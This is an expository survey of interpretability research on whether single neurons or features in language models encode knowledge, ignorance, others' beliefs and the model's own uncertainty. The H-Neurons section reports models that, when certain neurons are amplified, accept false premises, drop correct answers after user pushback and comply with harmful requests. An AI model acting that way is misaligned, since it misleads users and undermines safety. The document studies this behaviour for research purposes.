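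These experiments concern image classifiers, and the classes are the categories the networks output, so the results do not show whether a language model needs selective neurons for something as abstract as its own ignorance. Leavitt and Morcos cite mixed evidence from language networks. In one study, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones, while in another, removing a "sentiment neuron" had unclear effects. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how a network functions. That conclusion is fair when the only evidence for a neuron's importance is a high selectivity score, but too strong when steering the neuron has specific effects that steering random neurons cannot match.

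## Do single units respond to the idea of knowing, in a text or in another mind?

Many units in language models respond to words about knowing, but the records of these units mostly suggest that they respond to the topic, not to whether anyone knows anything. The evidence for units that track what a character in a story knows is weaker, partly because the usual tests don't distinguish ignorance from false belief.

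### The words "knowledge" and "ignorance"

Neuronpedia is a public website that catalogues units in language models, often with passages that activate them. Many of its records concern GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and most of the relevant ones describe dictionary features, not neurons. A dictionary feature here is a direction in the model's residual stream. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns thousands of these directions so that adding a few of them together roughly reproduces the residual stream vector at any token. Joseph Bloom trained autoencoders for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features at each layer, although the vector has only 768 entries.

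One feature on Neuronpedia reaches an activation of 39.1 on the word "knowledge". It also reaches 13.7 on "ignorance", 13.1 on "knowledgeable", 8.5 on "expertise" and 5.0 on "ignorant". Its activation on "knowledge" varies with context, from about 20 to 39 in the listed passages. The highest values come from phrases such as "skills, knowledge and networks", where the word means learning in general. Lower values often come from news reports about who knew of some event. In these reports, the activation is similar whether or not anyone knew, at 25.9 in "a source with knowledge of the situation" and 25.3 in "we have no knowledge of them". These passages are not minimal pairs, but they suggest that the feature responds to the topic of knowledge rather than to whether someone has it.

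Opposites tend to occur in similar sentences, so a model can easily give them similar vectors. Another feature on Neuronpedia comes from the residual stream before the first layer, where a token's vector does not yet contain information about the surrounding words. The site estimates that this feature directly raises the score of "knowledge" as the next token by 3.71 and that of "ignorance" by 1.69. The increase for "ignorance" is slightly larger than for "expertise" or "wisdom".

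Other features are more one-sided. GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the site's descriptions, summarised one as "words related to lack of knowledge or understanding". According to Neuronpedia, this feature most strongly promotes "ignorant" and "ignorance", followed by "prejudice", with "clueless" and "foreigner" further down the list. These words suggest ignorance as a character flaw more than a lack of knowledge. A feature's description can also differ from the tokens it promotes. GPT-4o-mini described another Neuronpedia feature as "references to the concept of ignorance", but that feature most strongly promotes "Gaal", "hog" and "Bey".

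Two feature descriptions on Neuronpedia relate more closely to what a person knows. A layer 3 feature is described as responding to phrases "describing someone's lack of awareness or knowledge", and a layer 7 feature to "mentions of people knowing or being aware of something". Minimal pairs such as "Ana knows which sport he played" and "Ana has no idea which sport he played" would test these descriptions.

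Comparable records of raw neurons are harder to find. Neuronpedia users described neuron 633 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small as "Forms of know" and as forms of "know" that follow "who", while GPT-4 Turbo suggested "uncertainty and not knowing the outcome". All three descriptions would fit a neuron that responds to "who knows", which usually means that nobody knows, but the record has no activations or scores to check this. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* provides GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2, though machine-written descriptions are often unreliable.

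A dictionary feature usually doesn't correspond to a single neuron. Neuronpedia lists the residual stream entries that contribute most to the direction of a feature described as "the concept of lacking knowledge or understanding". The largest accounts for only 0.4% of the total weight, about three times what it would be if all 768 entries had equal weight.

### Features that turn "is" into "might"

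A unit that recognises words about uncertainty may also make the model hedge. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for units that do both in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They gave it 450 short stories, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. In 150 stories, the evidence settled the answer. For example, if the pencil is in neither the red box nor the white one, it is in the blue one. In the other 300, the evidence left the answer open, so the model should have written that the pencil "might" be in a particular box.

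The model was correct on every story with a certain answer. On stories without one, it was wrongly certain in 14% of scored replies. When instructed to write "I don't know" if the story did not settle the answer, it failed to do so 27% of the time. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave an unjustified 5 in 80% of cases.

Mazzaccara and colleagues searched for the responsible units using transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP block with a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. They compared each feature's average activation on the two kinds of story, divided the difference by the spread, and corrected for the number of tests. For the 500 most selective features, they estimated how strongly each one pushed the model towards "is" or "did" and away from "might" or "could". They ranked features by selectivity and effect together, leaving out any that were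 selective for one kind of story but pushed the model towards the answer for the other. Neuronpedia's labels for the most influential uncertainty features include "possibility" and "variations of could".

They then turned down the top 20 uncertainty features on stories where the model had correctly hedged and, in a separate test, the top 20 certainty features on stories where it had correctly written "is".

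| Activation kept | Correct on open stories | Correct on settled stories |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69% | 100% |
| 50% | 39% | 100% |
| 25% | 16% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

Setting the uncertainty features to zero cut the probability of "might" or "could" from 0.94 to 0.02, while turning down 20 random features left the score on open stories at 99%. Mazzaccara and colleagues had selected the uncertainty features using these same correct answers, which could inflate the effect somewhat, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop when turning down random features had no effect.

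Raising the features' activation also helped on stories where the model had been wrongly certain. At 2.5 times the usual level, 32 of 34 such answers became correct. At three times, 30 of 82 unjustified answers in the other format changed to "I don't know", so the features affect more than the choice of the word "might". Raising them also improved the answers in Italian and Chinese. But only one of 241 unjustified scores of 5 fell.

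Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model is certain by default, supported by many shared features, and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default. On this account, the model is overconfident when that group doesn't activate strongly enough. The null result for certainty also has a simpler explanation. The model never wrote "must" in these answers, only ordinary assertions such as "is", which many features can support because the word is so common. The researchers estimated that the certainty features contributed almost nothing to the output, so removing them was unlikely to matter. An experiment with "must" would better test whether the model has features for necessity.

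The experiment tested one model, which answered without first writing out its reasoning. It also concerns uncertainty created by the story. The features may respond when the clues leave two boxes possible but stay inactive when the model is asked about an athlete it has never encountered.

### Brain cells that follow another person's belief

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe or want "theory of mind", and they often test it with false beliefs. For example, Tom sees a jar on a table and leaves, and then someone moves the jar to a cupboard. A person who is asked where Tom thinks the jar is, and says it is on the table, has separated Tom's belief from the facts.

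In *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded from 212 single cells while 11 patients listened to such stories and answered questions. The patients were awake during surgery to implant electrodes for deep brain stimulation, mostly to treat tremor or Parkinson's disease. The cells were in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that earlier imaging studies had linked to thinking about other people.

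In 49 of the cells (23%), activity during the question predicted whether the other person's belief was true or false. About five cells would be expected to pass this test by chance, since a cell with no information had a 2.5% chance of passing. The combined activity of the 49 cells predicted whether the belief was true or false with 78% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

The cells might have responded only to a mismatch between past and present. To check, the researchers used stories about photographs. In one, you photograph a jar on the table and then move the jar, so the picture is outdated, like Tom's belief. Only 11 of the 49 cells also distinguished outdated pictures from accurate ones, and a decoder trained on beliefs did no better than chance on pictures.

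A second control comes closer to testing what Tom knows. In some stories, you moved the jar after Tom had left, but he watched through the window. The jar ended up in the same place as in the ordinary false-belief stories, and the only difference was whether Tom saw you move it. The cells distinguished the two kinds of story with 77% accuracy, about as well as in the main test.

The researchers also compared beliefs about others with beliefs about oneself, using 112 more cells in four other patients. Of these, 31 distinguished the patient's own imagined false beliefs from true ones. Cells that tracked other people's beliefs predicted the patient's own with 49% accuracy, again no better than chance. If language models also track the two separately, a neuron that tracks whether Ana knows an answer may be useless for detecting whether the model does.

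These results are correlations, since the researchers did not stimulate or silence the cells. In the main test, however, decoding accuracy fell from 72% when patients answered correctly to 56% when they answered wrongly, so the cells' activity was at least related to performance.

### The search for the same selectivity in language models

Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, applied a similar test to versions of Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2 with up to 40 billion parameters. They used 76 trials in pairs, one with a true belief and one with a false belief, followed by the same question. The units were entries of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons. They averaged each entry's values over the question's tokens, then compared the true-belief and false-belief trials with a Mann–Whitney test, which, like AUROC, uses only the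 order of the values.

In Falcon-40B, 6.3% of the entries in the most responsive layer passed. The average share for that layer was 3.9% in models with at least 12 billion parameters and 0.6% in those with at most 7 billion. Larger models also answered false-belief questions more accurately, and the best model got 69% right. The average accuracy across all models was 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

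These shares are hard to interpret. At the threshold of 0.05, 5% of entries that don't distinguish the two groups of stories would normally pass by chance, and Jamali and colleagues do not report a correction for testing thousands of entries. They also selected the best layer in each model. Compared with a 5% chance rate, 6.3% is slightly high and 3.9% is no excess. But the true chance rate was probably below 5%, because the paired stories had very similar wording, which makes the two groups more alike than random ones. Consistent with this, Falcon's first layers had no responsive entries. Shuffling the labels within pairs would show how many entries pass by chance.

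Jamali and colleagues scrambled the words of each story. This lowered the share of responsive entries in the larger models, so their responses depended on the original sentences. But scrambling removed every other meaning along with the beliefs. In one false-belief story, Mary puts fish in a jewellery box while her son "wasn't looking". In the matching story, she puts jewellery in the box and he "sees it". An entry that responds to words about not seeing could separate these stories without representing what the son believes. In another pair, a wallet falls to the floor in one story and stays where it was in the other, so an entry could be tracking only whether the object moved. The photograph test in the human study addresses this second possibility, but the researchers did not apply it to the models' entries.

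A classifier that used all of a layer's entries did better, identifying the kind of belief with an average accuracy of 75% in the larger models and 67% in the smaller ones, compared with 55% after scrambling. To prevent memorisation, the researchers kept the two stories of each pair together, in either the training data or the test data. The result suggests that information about the stories is spread over many entries, but it is not evidence that the model uses that information.

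A model can also pass a false-belief test by repeating a familiar plot. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on stories such as one about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Llama 3 8B Instruct correctly completed 87.5% of the false-belief versions, but only 41% when the container was open. In stories about a moved object, it scored 68% when the character was away and 19% when the character was present. Always naming the label or the original place would produce this pattern, but the model can't have done only that, because it scored 89.5% on the container stories when the character had learned the truth. Even so, a unit selective for false-belief stories in such a model may be responding to the familiar plot. These models are small by current standards, and a larger one might not make the same mistakes, but testing it would still require these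 controls.

### A tiny set of weights

Wu and colleagues also asked which of a model's weights, the fixed numbers that it learns in training, matter for these tasks. They scored each weight $\theta_i$ by how steeply the error $\ell_k$ on each of $n$ training stories changed with it:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

The researchers selected the weights with the highest scores and removed any that also mattered for ordinary text. They then replaced the rest with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. In Llama 3 8B, average performance over eight versions of the stories fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. Changing as few as 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in a model of that size, could have effects of this kind. Changing random weights had no comparable effect. The researchers tried several fractions and reported the one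 that lowered performance most, so the drops are probably somewhat larger than they would be for a fraction fixed in advance.

The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, according to Stevens Institute of Technology. The weights affected more than social reasoning, although *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (Petrova, 2025) describes them as specialised for it. The altered models also became worse at copying a passage word for word, and most lost accuracy on a general multiple-choice exam. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how attention tracks word positions, which any task involving a long passage needs. Jamba, a model that handles positions differently, had no such vulnerable set of weights.

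Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores are also evidence against a specialised store of beliefs. After the change, its score on false-belief container stories rose from 87.5% to 96%, while its score with the container open fell from 41% to 17%. The model apparently became less able to use the detail that the container was open, and kept giving the usual answer. A sensitive weight has the same value at every token, so it cannot be a selective unit that is active for one character and inactive for another.

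### Ignorance is different from false belief

If Tom saw the jar on the table and missed the move, he has a false belief and will name the wrong place. If he never saw the jar, he has no belief about where it is. In both cases he does not know where it is, so an experiment that only compares false beliefs with true ones cannot determine whether a unit responds to error or to lack of knowledge. It could also respond to the fact that Tom missed an event. Four versions of the story would separate these possibilities:

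| Story | Tom's belief | Unit for false belief | Unit for ignorance of the place | Unit for a missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom watches you move the jar to the cupboard | cupboard (right) | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Tom leaves, and you move the jar to the cupboard | table (wrong) | active | active | active |
| Tom leaves, and you move the jar but put it back | table (right) | inactive | inactive, arguably | active |
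| You put the jar in the cupboard before Tom arrives | none | inactive | active | active |

The human recordings with Tom at the window come close to this design, but they compare a wrong belief with a right one and don't include a case where someone has no belief.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, test ignorance, though not in single units. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. It is instructed to answer "unknown" if the character is unaware of the contents. For example, if Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does, Carla believes the cup holds coffee but has no belief about what the bottle holds.

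Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on two related stories and copied activations from one run into the other. In one experiment, the original story's answer was "coffee", its second drink, and the other story's answer was "tea", its first drink. Copying the last token's vector from the other story's run between layers 34 and 52 changed the original story's answer to "beer", its first drink. The vector therefore carried something like "the first drink" rather than the word "tea". Copying it after layer 56 did produce "tea", because the model had by then used the position to look up the drink, a step the researchers call a lookback.

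They used the same method to change whether a character knew something. In one story, a sentence established that a character could not observe the other's actions, and the model answered "unknown". In the other story, the character could observe them. When the researchers copied the activations at that sentence from the second story into the first, between layers 10 and 23, the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. From layer 31 onwards, copying the activations at the question and answer instead had the same effect. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to copy both to change the answer. They infer that the model marks the sentence about who can see whom, and that later tokens use this mark to retrieve what the observed character did.

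This is stronger evidence than selectivity, because changing the activations changed what the model wrote about the character's knowledge. Each experiment used 80 stories with only two characters each, and the model had already answered correctly on all of them. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

A model that works this way would not need a neuron for "Carla knows", because it could store who saw whom at one token and retrieve the relevant drink only when needed to answer a question. Some neuron might still become active when the model finds no belief to retrieve and prepares to answer "unknown". Prakash and colleagues copied whole residual-stream vectors, or combinations of many entries, so their experiments don't show whether any single MLP neuron does this.

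## Do single neurons carry the model's own uncertainty?

A story can state what Carla knows, but a question about Michael Dorvane contains no information about whether the model can answer it. A neuron that tracks the model's own uncertainty therefore has to draw on what the model did or did not learn in training. Researchers have reported neurons associated with wrong answers, true answers, ambiguous questions and unsure predictions. Most of these neurons measurably affect what the model writes, but a simpler explanation, in which they don't signal ignorance, usually fits the evidence too.

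### Neurons that predict a wrong answer

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that predict hallucinations in six open models. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times with some randomness in how the model generated its answers. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that held the answer, so that the researchers could treat filler such as "The answer is" separately.

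A neuron with a high activation may still add little to the residual stream if its output vector is short. Gao and colleagues therefore measured the length of the vector that each neuron adds, relative to the output $y$ of its whole block:

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert a_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.5 to an output of length 20 scores 0.025. The measure ignores sign, so it treats a gated neuron's positive and negative activations alike.

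For each reply, they averaged every neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens. They then trained a sparse probe with an L1 penalty to separate the answer tokens of wrong replies from the answer tokens of correct replies and the remaining tokens of both. Neurons with positive weights in this probe are the H-Neurons. The researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best combination of accuracy on held-out replies and performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed.

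The probe selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in every model, and only about nine in Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues tested it on single replies to new questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong replies, so guessing would score 50%. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (another general collection) and BioASQ (a biomedical one). They also asked about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, that of a probe trained on the same number of random neurons.

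| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
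| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On the three collections about real things, H-Neurons beat random neurons by 7 to 20 percentage points. The biomedical result can't be due to memorised names, because the probe was trained only on trivia. However, the probe still misclassifies between a quarter and a third of the biomedical replies. Random neurons also do better than guessing, so some information about errors is spread widely through the models.

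The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, whose H-Neurons scored 43.1% on invented entities, while random neurons scored 50.6%. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe the advantage over random neurons as consistent across all models and settings. A question about a medicine that does not exist is a clear case of ignorance, so the few neurons that predict this model's trivia errors do not track ignorance in general.

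The other models' high scores on invented entities are also hard to interpret. A model answers a trivia question truthfully by naming something, but when asked about a nonexistent medicine, it can only be truthful by declining to answer or saying that the medicine doesn't exist. The probe may be separating answers from refusals, which is probably easier than separating right answers from wrong ones. This would explain why even random neurons reach 80.9% in Mistral 7B.

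### Over-compliance or ignorance?

Gao and colleagues tested what H-Neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 silences the neurons, 1 leaves them unchanged and 3 triples their activations. Because one neuron supplies only a tiny part of its block's output, its relative contribution grows almost in proportion to the factor.

Some of the test questions rested on a false premise, such as that cats have feathers. Others came with a passage that contained made-up facts. In another test, the researchers challenged the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and recorded how often it gave up a correct answer. As the factor rose, the models generally accepted more false premises, followed the made-up passages more often and abandoned more correct answers. They also complied with harmful requests more often.

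The effects were moderate. On average, these rates rose by about 3 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and by 2.4 in the three larger ones. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the share of abandoned answers rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this account, a model hallucinates because a user asks for an answer and the model supplies one. The results do count against the idea that these neurons signal ignorance. Strengthening a signal for "I can't answer this" should make a model decline or object more often, but these models objected less.

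Weaker recall could produce much of the same pattern. A model that has trouble retrieving facts about cats is less likely to reject the claim that they have feathers. It is also more likely to rely on a passage in its prompt, and to drop a correct answer when someone questions it. The passage test is a doubtful measure of over-compliance because the prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, and the "compliance rate" is just its accuracy in doing so. Weaker recall is a poorer explanation for compliance with harmful requests, although disturbing a model can also weaken its refusals. Scaling the same number of random neurons, and counting how many ordinary trivia questions the model still answers correctly at each scaling factor, would help to decide between these explanations.

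The labels used to train the probe allow another explanation. A neuron that is active on any factual answer, true or false, separates the answer tokens of wrong replies from filler. Filler supplied half of the training examples, so the probe could give such a neuron a positive weight even if it responded equally to right and wrong answers. Tripling its activation might make the model more likely to name something, which would look like compliance. These neurons alone could not have produced the results in the table, because there the probe received only answer tokens, but they could be among those the researchers scaled.

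The original contrast between questions does not isolate compliance either, because the models complied with all 2,000 questions. The groups differ in whether the answers were right, and probably also in how well known the subjects of the questions were. Some wrong answers may come from ignorance and others from error despite stored knowledge, two causes that Simhi and colleagues separated. A neuron could predict wrong answers by responding to obscure names or to a weak preference for the chosen answer, even if it has nothing to do with pleasing the user.

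Gao and colleagues also tested whether H-Neurons exist before chat training. They applied each probe, without retraining it, to the corresponding base model, which has only learned to continue text. The AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on all three collections of real questions, and above 0.86 for both Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most of the models, chat training also changed the weights of H-Neurons less than those of most other neurons. In Mistral Small, the H-Neurons' average rank was about 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the least change.

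The transfer is good evidence that chat training did not create the signal. The transfer fits the compliance account less well, since base models have not been trained to satisfy users. Gao and colleagues reply that next-token training already rewards fluent continuations, true or not, so a base model also learns to fill gaps with guesses. But a neuron that responds to unfamiliar material would transfer just as well.

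### Truth neurons and multiple choice

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for the opposite, neurons that support true answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. Each prompt offered one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order. The researchers used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron raised the probability of each letter, and took the difference:

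$$T_j = \mathrm{IG}_j(\text{right letter}) - \mathrm{IG}_j(\text{wrong letter}).$$

A neuron that raises the probability of both letters equally therefore scores zero. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly and kept neurons that were among the most influential on at least 40% of them. They then used a separate half of the questions to test whether the average $T_j$ was above zero, correcting for the number of tests. The search included attention as well as MLP blocks, so not all of these units are neurons in the sense used here.

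The researchers set the selected units to zero and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA ten times, shuffling the order of the answers each time.

| Model | Units set to zero | Accuracy before | Random units set to zero | Truth neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
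| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% |

Random units made almost no difference, so the selected units matter for this task. Li, Cao and colleagues infer that the selected units encode truthfulness in general, partly because the damage was similar across most categories of question. The damage was smaller for questions about people who are easily confused with each other, and these questions depend on details about a particular person.

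However, the search favored any unit that helps the model output the letter of its preferred answer, even though such a unit might play no part in deciding which answer is true. With two options, a model that lost track of which letter belongs to which answer would score about 50%, and four of the six models ended within a percentage point of that. Llama 3.1 8B fell below 50%, so it either came to prefer the misconceptions or often failed to name an option properly. OLMo 2 7B was close to guessing before the researchers changed anything, so its 655 "truth neurons" are hard to interpret.

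Tests on other questions do not remove this doubt, because they were also multiple choice. With the truth neurons set to zero, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70.2% to 62.4% on a two-option version of TriviaQA and from 61.3% to 53.9% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question. OLMo 2 7B lost less than one percentage point on TriviaQA but fell from 50.8% to 28.1% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A loss of truthfulness should have affected both scores, so damage to the model's ability to handle more options would explain the difference better. Qwen2.5 3B improved slightly on MMLU.

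The number of truth neurons also depends on a threshold that the researchers adjusted by hand for each model. They report that a strict threshold left too few neurons to have an effect, while a loose one included so many that the model stopped following instructions. Having the model write full answers to the same questions, without options, would show whether the neurons matter outside multiple choice. Even then, a neuron that helps a model choose true answers may not indicate whether the model knows the answer, because the search left out every question the model got wrong.

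### Neurons for ambiguous questions

A model can also have reason to be unsure when a question is ambiguous. "Who was the president in 1989?" has a different answer for each country, and a model may know many of them. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared such questions with clearer versions, for example one that adds "in Russia". They took the questions from two collections and tested chat versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B.

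Their "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, which they read after layer 14 and averaged over all $T$ tokens of the input:

$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,i}.$$

A linear probe on all the entries, trained on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, classified new questions with 91% to 97% accuracy. The researchers then added random noise to the entries with the largest weights to see which ones the probe depended on most. It depended most on one entry in Mistral (number 2070), one in Gemma (number 1995) and three in Llama. These entries were the same in both collections. New probes that used only these entries were nearly as accurate as the full probes.

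Zhang and colleagues also steered the entries. They computed a direction that separated ambiguous questions the model had declined to answer from clear ones, and in each collection applied it to 500 ambiguous questions that the model had answered directly. When they changed only the selected entries, Llama declined or asked for clarification on 50% to 52% of the questions, Mistral on 18% to 24% and Gemma on 12% to 13%. Changing the whole vector raised the share to between 54% and 93%. Steering the selected entries in the opposite direction turned 17% to 56% of refusals into answers.

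Changing the selected entries can therefore affect whether a model answers. But the steering direction came from questions that differed both in ambiguity and in how the model replied, so it may be a direction for abstaining rather than for ambiguity. The researchers compared changing the selected entries with changing larger sets of highly ranked entries and the whole vector, but not with equally strong changes to random entries.

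Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already found enormous values in entry 2070 of Mistral 7B's residual stream, at the first token and at some punctuation marks and minor words such as "of". They showed that such values occur in only a few entries, are often thousands of times larger than the typical value, and hardly vary with the text. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, tested the base version of the Mistral model that Zhang and colleagues used. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. When they set the massive values to zero, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5 to about 26 million. When they replaced each one with its average, perplexity did not change.

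Averaging over tokens can turn such a constant into a measure of length. Suppose that entry 2070 is 300 at the first token and close to 0 at the others. Its average is about 37.5 over eight tokens and 30 over ten. The clear questions are mostly ambiguous ones with some detail added, so they tend to be longer. A probe could then identify them by their lower average, even if the entry held no information about ambiguity.

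This explanation is an inference from the studies together, and none of them tested it. Large values at words such as "of" would also weaken the link with length. But the explanation fits other results. Sun and colleagues found that the massive values in Mistral 7B form in layer 2, and the probes of Zhang and colleagues reached nearly their full accuracy before layer 5. The probes also classified 89% to 98% of TriviaQA questions as clear, as expected if those questions were long. A simple check would be to compare clear and ambiguous questions with the same number of tokens.

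*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found a weaker signal using more closely matched questions, such as a question about the film *Casino Royale* and the same question about "the 2006 film". The study used activations at the last token rather than averaging, and measured the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within them. In Qwen3-4B, the separation between real and invented entities grew in the middle layers, but the separation between clear and ambiguous questions did not grow notably. Steering with the average difference between clear and ambiguous questions still changed how often the model abstained, so the activations did contain something relevant. These results don't directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because the two studies used different models and reading positions.

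Even a neuron that really tracked ambiguity would reflect a property of the question, not the model's knowledge. It should activate on "Who was the president in 1989?" in a model that knows every president, and not activate on a clear question about Michael Dorvane's sport, even if the model doesn't know the answer.

### How entropy neurons flatten a prediction

Entropy neurons affect how confident a prediction is. Earlier researchers had noticed them in GPT-2 because their weights are large but seem to have little direct effect on the output. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

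After the last layer, a transformer rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation. It then multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix $U$ to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

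Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when every token is equally likely.

The unembedding matrix barely responds to some directions of the vector. Write the final vector as $r + n$, where $n$ is the part in those directions and $r$ is the rest, at right angles to it. Ignoring constant terms and taking the average of the vector's $d$ entries to be zero, the logits are

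$$z = \frac{U(r+n)}{s} \approx \frac{Ur}{s}, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}}{\sqrt d}.$$

An entropy neuron adds to $n$. This leaves $Ur$ unchanged but makes $s$ larger, so all the logits shrink by the same factor.

Because $r$ and $n$ are at right angles, a small addition has little effect. If $r$ has length 10 and $n$ starts at zero, adding a vector of length 5 raises the total length only to about 11.2 and shrinks the logits by about 11%. Halving them takes a vector of length 17.3, which is why large output weights are useful here. Suppose a model is naming someone's sport, only three tokens are possible, and an entropy neuron halves the logits:

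| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tennis" | 4 | 84% | 2 | 63% |
| "football" | 2 | 11% | 1 | 23% |
| "golf" | 1 | 4% | 0.5 | 14% |

The entropy rises from 0.76 to 1.31 bits, but the tokens stay in the same order of probability, so a program that always picks the most probable token would still write "tennis".

Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons in GPT-2 small write almost entirely to about a dozen directions, out of 768, that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. They then measured how much setting a neuron to its average value changed the model's error on 25,600 tokens, both normally and with the normalisation scale held fixed. For 100 random neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of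 it. They also found entropy neurons in other models, including Llama 2 7B.

Researchers usually find out what a last-layer neuron does by multiplying its output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. For an entropy neuron, the result is close to zero for every token, so a researcher who used only this method would wrongly conclude that the neuron does nothing.

### Token frequency neurons

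Stolfo and colleagues also described neurons that change confidence in another way. When a language model has little to go on, its predictions come to resemble the overall frequency of tokens in its training text, in which "the" is very likely and most names are not. A token frequency neuron pushes the logits along this pattern. If $f_i$ is the frequency of token $i$, its effect is roughly

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + c\,\log f_i,$$

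apart from a constant that leaves the probabilities unchanged. With a positive $c$, the odds of a common token against a rare one grow. If "the" is 1,000 times as frequent as some name, a $c$ of 0.1 doubles its odds against that name, because $1{,}000^{0.1} \approx 2$. Unlike an ideal entropy neuron, a token frequency neuron can therefore change which token comes first.

Stolfo and colleagues studied these neurons mainly in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count token frequencies directly. Contrary to their expectations, one of these neurons, neuron 417 in the last layer, lowered the logits of common tokens and raised those of rare ones when active. This brought the predictions closer to the true frequencies because the model otherwise tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron therefore reduces the model's confidence by correcting a bias,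 which again requires no information about whether the model knows a particular fact.

### When the context contradicts memory

If entropy neurons restrain confident predictions, they might also affect whether a model repeats a false statement from its prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" (*Context Copying Modulation*, 2025). A model can complete the sentence with "Italy" from the context, "France" from memory or something else. The researchers replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average and counted how many completions switched between these three types. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons.

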